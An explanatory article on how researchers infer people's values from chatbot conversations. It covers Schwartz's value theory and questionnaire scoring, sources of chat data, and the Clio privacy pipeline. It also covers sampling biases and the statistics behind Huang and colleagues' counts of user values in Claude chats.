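# Human values in everyday conversations with AI chatbots, and how a model could learn them

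## What is a value, and how could a chat reveal one?

Human values are the things people treat as important when they judge or choose, such as honesty, independence or family bonds. Psychologists have measured them with questionnaires for decades. Conversations with AI chatbots are a newer source of evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move home to look after a parent, or how to word a complaint to a landlord, usually reveals something about what matters to them. Researchers now search such conversations for values, and some are testing whether a chatbot could learn from the values they find.

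Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 volunteers to text with a chatbot over about a month. They reasoned that everyday chat could reveal people's values because values are closely tied to what people do and feel, which come up often in such conversations. How much a chat can reveal, though, depends on what we count as a value.

### Values, preferences and beliefs

Yun and colleagues distinguish between values, beliefs and preferences, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A value is what a person deems important, a belief is what they take to be true, and a preference is what they select over something else. For example, a traveller might pick a direct flight over a cheap one with a long layover. She believes the layover lasts nine hours, and she prefers the direct flight. Her value could be comfort or an evening at home with her children, but we can't tell which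 from the ticket alone.

One value can also lead to different choices when the options change. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that operate web pages for people, treats preferences as tied to the available options and values as higher-order goals that someone has to interpret in context. Frugality is one of its examples. A frugal shopper might buy the cheapest coat, or an expensive one that will last ten winters.

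Beliefs are harder to separate from values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory most of this research borrows, describes values in *Understanding values* as beliefs "linked inextricably to affect", meaning feeling. The distinction is still useful when reading a chat. A user who writes that eating less meat lowers emissions has stated a belief, but a reader can't tell from that sentence whether the user cares about emissions.

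### A strict definition and a loose one

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. A wish that comes and goes with the task doesn't meet this definition.

Researchers who label chat logs have needed a looser definition. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied conversations with its assistant, Claude. They counted as an assistant value any "normative consideration" that guides a reply, meaning one about what is good or ought to happen. They looked for users' values in a similar way, but with a narrower rule about evidence. A language model did the labelling, known as value extraction, and wrote its own labels of one to four words instead of choosing from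 a fixed list.

One of their worked examples shows how far apart the two definitions can be. A user wanted shorter titles for plastic chillies and fake puddings on a shopping site, and complained that the existing ones were too long and hard to read. The labels for this user were clarity, conciseness and efficiency. Those considerations plainly shaped the request, but they are hardly guiding principles in anyone's life, and the same person may write rambling letters to friends. A tally of values from chat logs therefore mixes lasting commitments with what people want from the job at hand, and it can't simply be laid beside a psychologist's survey. (Researchers who interview people directly sometimes use yet another definition, on which values are what a person attends to when choosing.)

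### Schwartz's nineteen values

Schwartz derives his values from three kinds of need that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. His original 1992 theory had ten values, and the 2012 revision divides the same range of values into 19.

| Part of the circle | Values, with the goal each one expresses |
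|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas); self-direction–action (freedom to decide what one does); stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power–dominance (control over people); power–resources (control through money and other resources) |
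| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security–personal (safe immediate surroundings); security–societal (a safe and stable society); tradition (keeping up cultural, family or religious customs); conformity–rules (obeying rules and laws); conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility (a sense of one's own smallness in the larger scheme) |
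| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–dependability (being someone the in-group can rely on); benevolence–caring (devotion to the in-group's welfare); universalism–concern (equality and justice for all); universalism–nature (protecting the environment); universalism–tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself) |

The rows form a circle, so the last one adjoins the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, because a person can pursue both in one act. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, Schwartz and colleagues note that defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. A decision contains a value tension when two values that matter to it favour different answers. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of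 real chatbot conversations, and found value tensions in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the revised circle on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them students, and the answers largely followed the predicted order. A few positions remained doubtful, including that of universalism–nature. They also warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not always the one that conflicts with it most. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports on 90 later samples, and in 65% of them the analysis could distinguish all 19 values. Schwartz does not see this as a problem. In his view, the values blend into one another as colours do, and researchers may divide the circle into as many values as they find useful.

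### How the questionnaire turns answers into a profile

The usual instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Schwartz's sample portraits include "It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", for conformity. Respondents only have to recognise themselves in the portraits, rather than describe their own values in the abstract.

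Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three answers for each value, then subtracts the respondent's own mean across all 57 answers:

centred score for a value = average of its three answers − average of all 57 answers

The invented figures below show why the subtraction matters. Ana's answers across the whole questionnaire average 4.0. Ben agrees more readily with everything, and his answers average 5.0.

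| Person and value | Three answers | Average | Own mean | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, benevolence–caring | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Ana, tradition | 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Ana, power–dominance | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Ben, tradition | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

Ana and Ben have the same raw average for tradition, but tradition ranks lower among Ben's values than among Ana's. Poole and Jahanbakhsh explain that a negative score marks a value that the person places below their own average. Ben's −1.0 doesn't mean that he rejects tradition, since he answered "somewhat like me" three times.

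Schwartz generally favours relative scores because behaviour tends to reflect trade-offs between values. However, these scores don't show how strongly a person holds values overall. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so someone passionate about everything and someone lukewarm about everything can get identical scores. Together, the 19 scores make up a value profile, though a profile can also be written as a description. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which covers findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities even though most groups have similar averages, so it is worth drawing up a profile for each person.

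### Stated values, implied values and a family reunion

Unlike the PVQ, which deliberately leaves out context, a chat consists almost entirely of context. This matters because people's priorities change with circumstances. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023), an overview of methods for working out what people value, gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A single conversation is evidence of a person's priorities at that moment. Their lasting priorities have to be inferred from many conversations or assumed.

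In a chat, a user's values can be stated or implied. A stated value is one the user puts into words, and an implied value is one a reader infers from what the user asks for, chooses or dwells on. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user planning a family reunion and weighing a nice resort against a modest campground. The user wants everyone to come and wants the reunion to strengthen the family's bonds.

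Huang and colleagues label only the values that a user explicitly states, to protect privacy. Here that gives "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", because the user only alluded to the difference in cost.

A reader who accepts implied values would go further, connect "everyone" with the price gap, and conclude that the user doesn't want poorer relatives to stay away. That may well be right, but the same message could come from someone who is paying for everyone and is short of money, or from someone who already badly wants the resort and hopes to hear that it's fine.

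An observer could also ignore what the user says and look only at what they book. This approach, called revealed preference, goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. He proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, a step that economists have largely declined to take, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the user books the campground, the observer learns that they chose it over the resort at those prices. Inclusivity could explain the choice, but so could thrift, a love of the outdoors or a family habit of camping. The observer would miss "family bonds", the one value the user named, because either place could have hosted the reunion.

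Huang and colleagues applied a broader rule to the assistant's side of the conversation, drawing on Samuelson's idea. They labelled values that Claude either stated or demonstrated in its replies. If Claude had recommended the campground so that everyone could afford to come, they could have recorded "economic inclusivity" as an assistant-expressed value. That label would describe the reply, without claiming that the model holds the value. The counts for users and the assistant therefore rest on different standards of evidence.

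Even the strict rule sometimes lets through values that the user may not hold. In another of the worked examples, a user asked the chatbot to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam, then asked for a text that was "trustworthy" and could pass as written by a human. The labelling model returned "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". The user had asserted a religious ruling, but a student could have typed the same words to get help with an essay.

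*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they will choose next. In the study, 267 people each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude received the past choices and another received the instructions, and both tried to predict the participant's decisions in 13 new pairs. The choices yielded 74% correct predictions and the instructions 71%, a small gap, and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the participants. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they did about as well as the choices, which suggests that preferences can be put into words but people have trouble doing so. The study tested only lottery choices, though, and an appetite for risk is very different from a value such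 as caring about one's family.

A chat may show a choice together with the person's reason for it, which neither a survey nor a list of purchases does. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* argues for reading actions together with the reasons people give for them, because survey answers are often hypothetical and actions alone don't state the values behind them. The reunion planner describes a choice in progress and gives a reason for it in the same message.

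### From a chat to a trained model

The chatbots in these studies run on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it has learned in a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and writes a reply by predicting one small piece of text after another. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights. Telling a chatbot "I care about my family" only adds to the text the model uses in that conversation and leaves the weights unchanged.

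Developers often fine-tune a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same request, each marked with the reply someone judged better. Suppose the reunion planner sees two answers, one recommending the campground and the other the resort, and picks the first. Developers can collect many thousands of such judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply people picked. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well.

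The record usually contains the verdict but not the reason for it. The planner may have liked the concern for poorer relatives, or may just have found the first answer easier to read. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot replies rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and safety. Features they hadn't been asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusal, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture those qualities. A reward model trained on verdicts like these could learn to reward a certain length along with any values.

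Getting from the reunion planner's message to a changed assistant takes three steps. Developers have to read the values in the conversation, by one of the routes above. They then have to combine those values with the values of other people, many of whom will disagree, into an alignment target, which is the description or data that specifies how the model should behave. Finally, they have to train the model on that target. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. If half of reunion planners put closeness first and half put comfort, a labeller could read the values of ten thousand of them correctly and still not know what the assistant should tell the next one. Even if a team settled that question, fine-tuning might mostly teach the model to use the word "family" more often.

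## Where do the conversations come from, and whose are missing?

Nearly all chatbot conversations are private, so researchers who want to study the values in them first need access. AI companies can analyse their own logs. Some websites offer a free chatbot to people who agree to have their conversations published. Other teams pay people to chat or to share chats they already have. The source affects who is in the sample and what they talk about, and both affect which values researchers find.

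### Company logs, public logs and paid participants

Company logs are by far the largest source. Huang and colleagues used one week of Claude traffic from February 2025, but discarded more than half of it because the replies were mainly factual and so revealed few values. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Both companies relied on their privacy policies instead of asking users to opt in to the research, although OpenAI excluded anyone who had refused to let it train models on their messages.

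Outsiders can check a label by rereading the conversation in the two big public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not in company logs. OpenAI's team used WildChat to test its classifiers against human judgement because nobody on the team could look at the private messages.

The people in public logs are unusual. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that these users chose to visit a non-standard site, which skews the samples towards technical people. The requests in the logs support this. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues compared the collections with Claude traffic and found that many WildChat requests were for image-generator prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what a model would refuse. Someone who types an obscene request to see what happens isn't telling us much about their values. Poole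 and Jahanbakhsh's 25% figure for value tensions also comes from WildChat, so it may not hold for chatbot users in general.

Recruited participants can answer questions about themselves. In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, people filled in a long survey and then chatted with a range of models. The researchers told them to spend some of these chats on something important to them or on a divisive subject. Many of the conversations therefore involve values, but PRISM can't show how often values come up unprompted. In Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, participants choose between several replies to the same request, mainly so that researchers can study how much they disagree.

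A newer method combines everyday chats with a survey by asking people to download and donate their chat history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people on Clickworker, a site for small online jobs, to donate theirs. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used European data-access rights to collect the histories of 300 people, who also answered a survey. It accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had 60, so the same rule would have excluded more than half of that sample. Donation probably also puts off people whose chats cover an illness or an affair.

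| Source | Size | Who is in it | What they agreed to | What researchers know about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude logs, Huang and colleagues | 700,000 chats, of which 308,210 kept | Users of the free and Pro plans | Anthropic's privacy policy | Only counts across many chats |
| ChatGPT logs, Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million chats | Logged-in adults on consumer plans | OpenAI's privacy policy | Self-reported age, country, gender guessed from first names |
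| WildChat | About 1 million chats | Visitors to a free chatbot | Public sharing for research | Rough location |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million chats | Visitors to a site for comparing models | Terms of use that allow release | Almost nothing |
| PRISM | 8,011 chats | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | Research and public release | Detailed survey answers |
| Community Alignment | Nearly 200,000 comparisons of replies | Paid participants in five countries | Research and public release | Demographic answers |
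| Donated histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 chats | 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | Use of their full history for research | Self-reported age and gender |

None of these forms of consent covers the people users mention in a chat. When the reunion planner agrees to share her conversation, nobody asks the relatives she describes.

### How Clio summarises private chats

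Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying conversations that its researchers mostly don't read. Language models do the reading, and the researchers see only results for groups of chats. Suppose the reunion planner also mentions an aunt by name and a town of 900 people. Clio would handle her chat as follows:

1. A model answers a set question about the chat, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. The answer might be "plan an affordable family reunion".
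2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together. The planner's chat joins other requests about family events.
3. Clio drops any group that contains too few chats or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
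5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, and researchers see the titles, summaries and counts.

For the values study, Huang and colleagues instead asked which values the user states. They also removed any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy steps on 5,000 conversations. They counted information as private if it could point to an individual, a small group or a specific organisation. A language model checked for such information and found it in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final group summaries. On a separate test set, this checker was right 98% of the time. The results are good evidence that private information rarely reaches the final summaries, though not a mathematical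 guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that a summary can expose something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any member. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

Human reviewers compared 200 chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long chats on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the requests. These omissions could matter for studying values, because people may mention what they care about while discussing something else.

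### The price of releasing only totals

Clio gave Huang and colleagues totals for groups rather than labels for each chat, so by default they could relate only two features at a time. They could count how often a user's "family bonds" appeared with a particular value in Claude's reply, or with a supportive reply. But they couldn't tell whether Claude repeated users' values mainly when its reply was supportive, because that requires all three labels from the same chat.

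They got round this by collecting a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, of which 641,900 passed the filter for subjective chats. They first sorted these chats by type of reply, such as strong support or strong resistance, and then extracted the values separately within each type. A table of two features from the "strong support" group therefore covers three features, since the type of reply is already fixed. This works, but each extra feature means splitting the chats again, and more labels fall below the minimum count as the groups get smaller.

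Totals also don't show which chats came from the same person, so researchers can't use them to look for a person's lasting priorities across chats. Anthropic (2026) has since come closer to doing this in its June 2026 Economic Index report, by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 users to as many as 20 sessions from each user, again through a privacy-preserving system. That report is about work rather than values, but the same kind of link could produce value profiles of individuals, which would be far more sensitive than totals.

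### Who uses chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, equal to roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to Chatterji and colleagues. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than 1 billion people were using it. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of conversations.

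Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, topics on which we might expect people to talk most openly about what matters to them. At June 2025 volumes, that would still be about 50 million messages a day.

This kind of use may be growing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled a chat "expressing" if the user mostly shared feelings, statements or reflections. The share of such chats rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in all four countries. Among the same users, it rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, so the growth didn't come only from new kinds of users. When one of the researchers read 400 of these chats, nearly all also contained a request, and the personal details made the request specific. The reunion planner's message has the same form. If the trend holds elsewhere, logs from 2023 contain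 less of this material than logs from 2026.

The mix of users is also changing. Nearly half of the messages from adults in Chatterji and colleagues' data came from users under 26, but OpenAI reports that the share from people over 35 has since risen in almost every country. In the first months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names. People with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

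Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Those jobs' share of Claude use was also close to 30%. In ChatGPT, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Part of the gap comes from what each company counts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, so OpenAI says it probably understates technical use. Even so, a list of common values drawn from Claude conversations will lean towards what programmers and office workers ask for.

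Broad categories can hide differences that matter for values. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that OpenAI's 24-topic scheme puts questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice in the same "practical guidance" group. When they derived topics from the chats instead, religion stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil.

### How heavy users and work tasks tilt a count

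A few people write a large share of the chats. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, users had an average of 162 conversations, but the median was 60. A quarter of users had 15 or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more.

In the invented example below, two heavy users state the value "efficiency" in one chat out of ten, and eight light users state "family bonds" at the same rate.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
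|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 8 |
| Chats per person | 200 | 20 |
| Total chats | 400 | 160 |
| Value stated in 10% of chats | Efficiency | Family bonds |
| Count across all chats | 40 | 16 |
| Expected count with at most 20 chats per person | 4 | 16 |

Across all chats, efficiency outnumbers family bonds 40 to 16, although eight of the ten people talk about family. With a limit of 20 chats per person, family bonds outnumbers efficiency 16 to 4. The first count describes the assistant's traffic, and the second comes closer to describing the people. Chatterji and colleagues built samples of both kinds, one in proportion to how much people wrote and one with at most six messages per user. Huang and colleagues report the share of conversations in which a value appears, so their figures are closer to the first kind.

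Long chats can skew a sample in the same way. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues picked Claude's replies at random and then kept one per conversation. With that method, a chat with 40 replies is about 20 times as likely to be sampled as a chat with two.

The mix of tasks matters as well. Suppose users state "efficiency" in 10% of their work and study chats and 2% of their personal ones. About 35% of Claude chats are personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, according to Anthropic's June report. The expected shares are:

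weekday: 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 2% = 7.2%

weekend: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 6.0%

With ChatGPT's mix in June 2025, and counting all non-work messages as personal, the figure would be about 4.2%. People's values are the same in all three cases. The school calendar also changes the mix. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November and February, partly because some students were on winter break. A one-week sample, like the one in the 2025 values study, can't average out these swings. Comparing values within one type of task would help, but the task would then be one of the two features available in Clio.

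### People who don't use chatbots

Better sampling of logs can't bring in people who never use a chatbot. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes the company's largest interview project, which reached 80,508 people in 159 countries. All of them had Claude accounts, so they had already decided that an AI assistant was worth trying. People who avoid chatbots because of their faith, or because they would rather ask a neighbour, are missing from the data, even though their values bear directly on how an assistant ought to behave.

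*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) is one of the few studies to look for people who rarely or never use chatbots. It interviewed 23 Americans, of whom 14 had never used a chat model and most of the others had used one no more than ten times. Nineteen were women, and health care was the most common line of work. A group this small can raise concerns that are missing from the logs, but it can't show how common those concerns are. The participants also came through Prolific, a website for paid research, so they were at least comfortable with online forms. People without reliable internet access are missing from both the study and the logs.

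### Values voiced in other languages

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI. English-only samples therefore miss a great deal, and may miss a larger share of personal conversations than of practical ones. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 88.6% of the chats that asked for a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of the expressive chats. Most of that gap reflects the subjects people chose, but an English-only sample would still leave out a larger share of the expressive chats. Counting the chats in each language is also difficult, because standard software often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters.

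Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude's values dealt with the imbalance by sampling languages evenly. According to hilaryan's summary in *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), the study covered three models and the 20 most common languages on the platform, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. Even samples are good for comparing languages, but they don't represent the user base, and speakers of languages outside the top 20 are absent.

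Even conversations in other languages get English labels, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English keywords may under-represent other cultures' perspectives. For example, a Filipino user might feel *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude that can bind someone to a benefactor for life, and ask whether she may turn down a job with the uncle who paid for her schooling. A labeller might write "gratitude", "family loyalty" or "reciprocity". All three are defensible, but none conveys that refusing could be a serious wrong, and "gratitude" could equally describe a request for help with a thank-you card.

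Some evidence suggests that the models cope well with other languages. Clio sorted test chats into the right topic at least 92% of the time in each of 15 languages, including Georgian and Armenian. However, Claude had written those chats, and recognising a topic is easier than naming a value. A Claude model also produced the labels in the 2026 study. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for language bias in the labelling and couldn't fully rule it out.

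The privacy rules add to the problem because they filter out rare items. Even if the labeller kept *utang na loob* as a separate label, the filter would delete it and keep "gratitude" if only a few users in the sample expressed *utang na loob*.

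## Which values do people state when they talk to assistants?

When people state values to Claude, they most often say that the work they want done should be authentic, efficient and clear. None of Schwartz's 19 values appears by name in the top ten. The ranking comes from the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues and depends heavily on their rules for what counts as a user's value.

### From 700,000 chats to 2,483 values

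The study began with 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues had a smaller model sort the conversations into four levels, using examples of each, by how much personal judgement the assistant needed to answer. They kept only the conversations at levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Example in the instructions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, purely objective | "Do I need a visa for Japan?" | No |
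| 2, mostly objective | "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" | No |
| 3, mostly subjective | "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" | Yes |
| 4, purely subjective | "Should I change careers?" | Yes |

This left 308,210 chats, or 44% of the sample. The filter selects chats by what the answer requires, regardless of what the user has said. For example, a user might write that her father has just been diagnosed with diabetes and that she wants to look after him at home, then ask about the symptoms. The filter could discard this chat because the answer is mostly factual, even though she has said something about what matters to her. It also keeps questions about how to structure large software projects, which require judgement but may reveal little about anyone's values.

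Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the remaining chats. It had to look for values that the user expressed directly, focusing on what the user said about their "beliefs, preferences, or intentions". It also had to write two or three sentences of reasoning before giving its labels, and answer "none" if it found no clear value.

The instructions ruled out two kinds of evidence. A request for facts or technical help doesn't count, even on a subject that involves values, unless the user also makes a value judgement. A user who asks how a vegan diet affects iron levels should get a label only if they add a judgement, such as that killing animals is wrong. Text that the user shares for editing doesn't count either if someone else wrote it. A secretary who pastes in the chairman's patriotic speech for proofreading shouldn't be labelled as patriotic because of it. However, this second rule doesn't cover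 a novelist who pastes in a villain's speech that she wrote herself.

The word "preferences" probably matters more than either exclusion, because it let the labelling model treat a stated preference as evidence of a value. That is why the model labelled the seller who wanted shorter product titles as valuing "conciseness".

### The ten most common values

The labelling model found 2,483 different user values. Chats averaged 1.48 labels, but 54.9% had none, so all the labels come from about 139,000 chats, a fifth of the original 700,000. The first column of figures below is from Huang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from it.

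| User value | Share of subjective chats | Approximate number of chats | Share of chats with any stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | 11,700 | 8.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | 8,000 | 5.8% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | 6,800 | 4.9% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | 4,600 | 3.3% |
| Directness | 1.5% | 4,600 | 3.3% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | 4,600 | 3.3% |
| Clear communication | 1.4% | 4,300 | 3.1% |
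| Accuracy | 1.4% | 4,300 | 3.1% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% | 4,000 | 2.9% |
| Precision | 1.0% | 3,100 | 2.2% |

Authenticity, the most common value users express, appears in only 4% of the subjective chats, whereas "helpfulness", the most common assistant-expressed value, appears in 23.4%. If the average of 1.48 user values per chat includes chats with no values, as seems likely from the matching figures for Claude, there were about 148 user labels for every 100 chats. The ten most common values account for only about 18 of those, or roughly an eighth.

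The other seven-eighths could include a lot about family, faith and fairness. The labelling model wrote its own labels, so a common value could be split among many of them. People tend to use the same few words for what they want from a document, so chats about efficiency are counted under one label. Commitment to one's family could appear as "family bonds", "family loyalty" or "caring for parents", each with a smaller count. The privacy rules then remove the rarest labels. We can't conclude from the top ten that users care more about efficiency than about their families, or even that they mention it more often.

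The order within the top ten has the same weakness. Clarity, clear communication, directness and simplicity overlap in meaning, and their shares add up to 6.4%. A combined "plain writing" value would rank well above authenticity if no chat had more than one of these labels, but below it, at 2.2%, if the four always appeared together. The published totals don't show how often the labels coincided.

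Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduced this problem by merging labels before counting. Researchers manually grouped the 3,307 values from Claude's side of the 2025 study into 339 broader ones. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in 309,815 new chats. The researchers labelled users' values by the same process, but used them as a control, so that differences in what users wanted wouldn't distort comparisons of Claude's replies. A fixed list makes counting easier, but one drawn from an assistant's replies may not fit values that only users state.

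### What does "authenticity" mean here?

Huang and colleagues report in a footnote that the three tasks with the most chats labeled "authenticity" were creating marketing content, writing fiction, and preparing career materials or strategies. Without that context, a reader might take the label to mean that someone was trying to live by their own convictions.

Three requests could all get the label "authenticity" even though the users want different things. A cosmetics company wants a post that sounds authentic so that customers will trust the advertisement. A novelist wants authentic dialogue for a Glasgow shipyard in the 1950s so that readers will find the shipyard believable. A job applicant wants a cover letter that still sounds like her. She may be the only one talking about herself, but she might just be worried that an employer will spot text written by AI.

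So the label often describes the product the user wants rather than a life priority. It is still useful to an assistant, which has to know what makes a good cover letter for this applicant. Most other labels in the top ten are just as ambiguous. Professionalism might be a lifelong commitment for a nurse, or just the tone a student wants for one email to a landlord.

The footnote ranks tasks by the number of chats, but marketing copy and fiction are popular uses of a chatbot, and a popular task will supply many examples of almost any label. To find out whether authenticity has a special connection with marketing, we need to know how often it would appear there just because the task is popular.

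### Do user values appear in 45% of chats or 64%?

Huang and colleagues report that 54.9% of chats have no user values, which implies that 45.1% have at least one. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report user values in 64.3% of chats. The two figures come from different questions to the labelling model.

The lower figure comes from the instructions described above, under which only stated values count. The higher one comes from a separate prompt about whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values. That prompt begins with a question about what the user "expresses or strongly implies", and includes "no values" as one of seven possible answers. The model labeled 35.7% of chats "no values", and the other 64.3% were counted as chats with user values.

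For example, a user might ask for a weekly schedule that fits caring for her father around a full-time job, without saying why she wants to care for him. Under the first prompt, this is a request for practical help, so the right answer is "none". Under the second, the model could reasonably decide that she strongly implies a commitment to her father, and the chat would count.

The difference between the two figures, 19.2% of chats or about 59,000, is only a rough estimate of how often users imply a value without stating one. The model answered the two prompts separately, and its answers may be inconsistent for some chats. Six of the seven answers in the second prompt apply only if the user has expressed some value, which may have made the model more likely to find one. The second prompt also classes any refusal by Claude as strong resistance, so a refused request counts towards the 64.3%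 even if the user expressed no value. But strong resistance made up only 3% of chats, so refusals can't explain much of the gap.

The relevant figure for stated values is 45.1%. The broader measure is more helpful for comparing tasks because it is available separately for software development and creative writing. In software development, 70.3% of the subjective chats had no user values to respond to. In creative writing, only 12.1% had none, perhaps because it is hard to ask for a story without saying what it should be like.

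The mix of tasks also affects comparisons between models. Only 19.1% of chats with Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had no user values. Huang and colleagues suggest that this figure is low because its users asked for academic papers and creative writing unusually often, so it may not reflect stronger values among those users.

### Which values go with which tasks?

Huang and colleagues describe efficiency, clarity and authenticity as consistent across tasks. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the average. The three values scored 1.97, 2.03 and 2.28, which may be low compared with other user values but is still a lot of variation. For example, a value that appeared in 10% of the chats for one task and in none for four others would score about 2.

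To link a particular value to a particular task, the researchers used a statistic called the adjusted Pearson residual. It compares the number of times a value appears in a task with the number we would expect if values and tasks had nothing to do with each other:

residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − v) × (1 − t))

Here O is the observed count and E is the expected count, which is the total for the value times the total for the task, divided by the total number of labels. The share of all labels that belong to this value is v, and the share that come from this task is t. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference, so a residual of 3 means the observed count exceeds the expected count by about three times that size.

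In the invented example below, 400 of 10,000 labels are "authenticity", which makes v 0.04.

| Task | All labels | "Authenticity" observed | "Authenticity" expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing content | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | +2.6 |
| Relationship advice | 200 | 22 | 8 | +5.1 |
| Everything else | 7,800 | 278 | 312 | −4.2 |

For relationship advice, the calculation is (22 − 8) / √(8 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 14 / 2.74 = 5.1. Marketing would rank first by raw count, with more than four times as many "authenticity" labels as relationship advice, but its link with the value is weaker. The label makes up 5% of all labels in marketing and 11% in relationship advice, compared with 4% overall.

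The usual cut-off for a residual is about 2 when making a single comparison. But Huang and colleagues compared each task with 3,307 assistant-expressed values, and about 165 of them would pass that cut-off by chance alone. They therefore raised the cut-off to 4.33, using a standard adjustment, the Bonferroni correction. In the invented example, relationship advice would pass and marketing would not.

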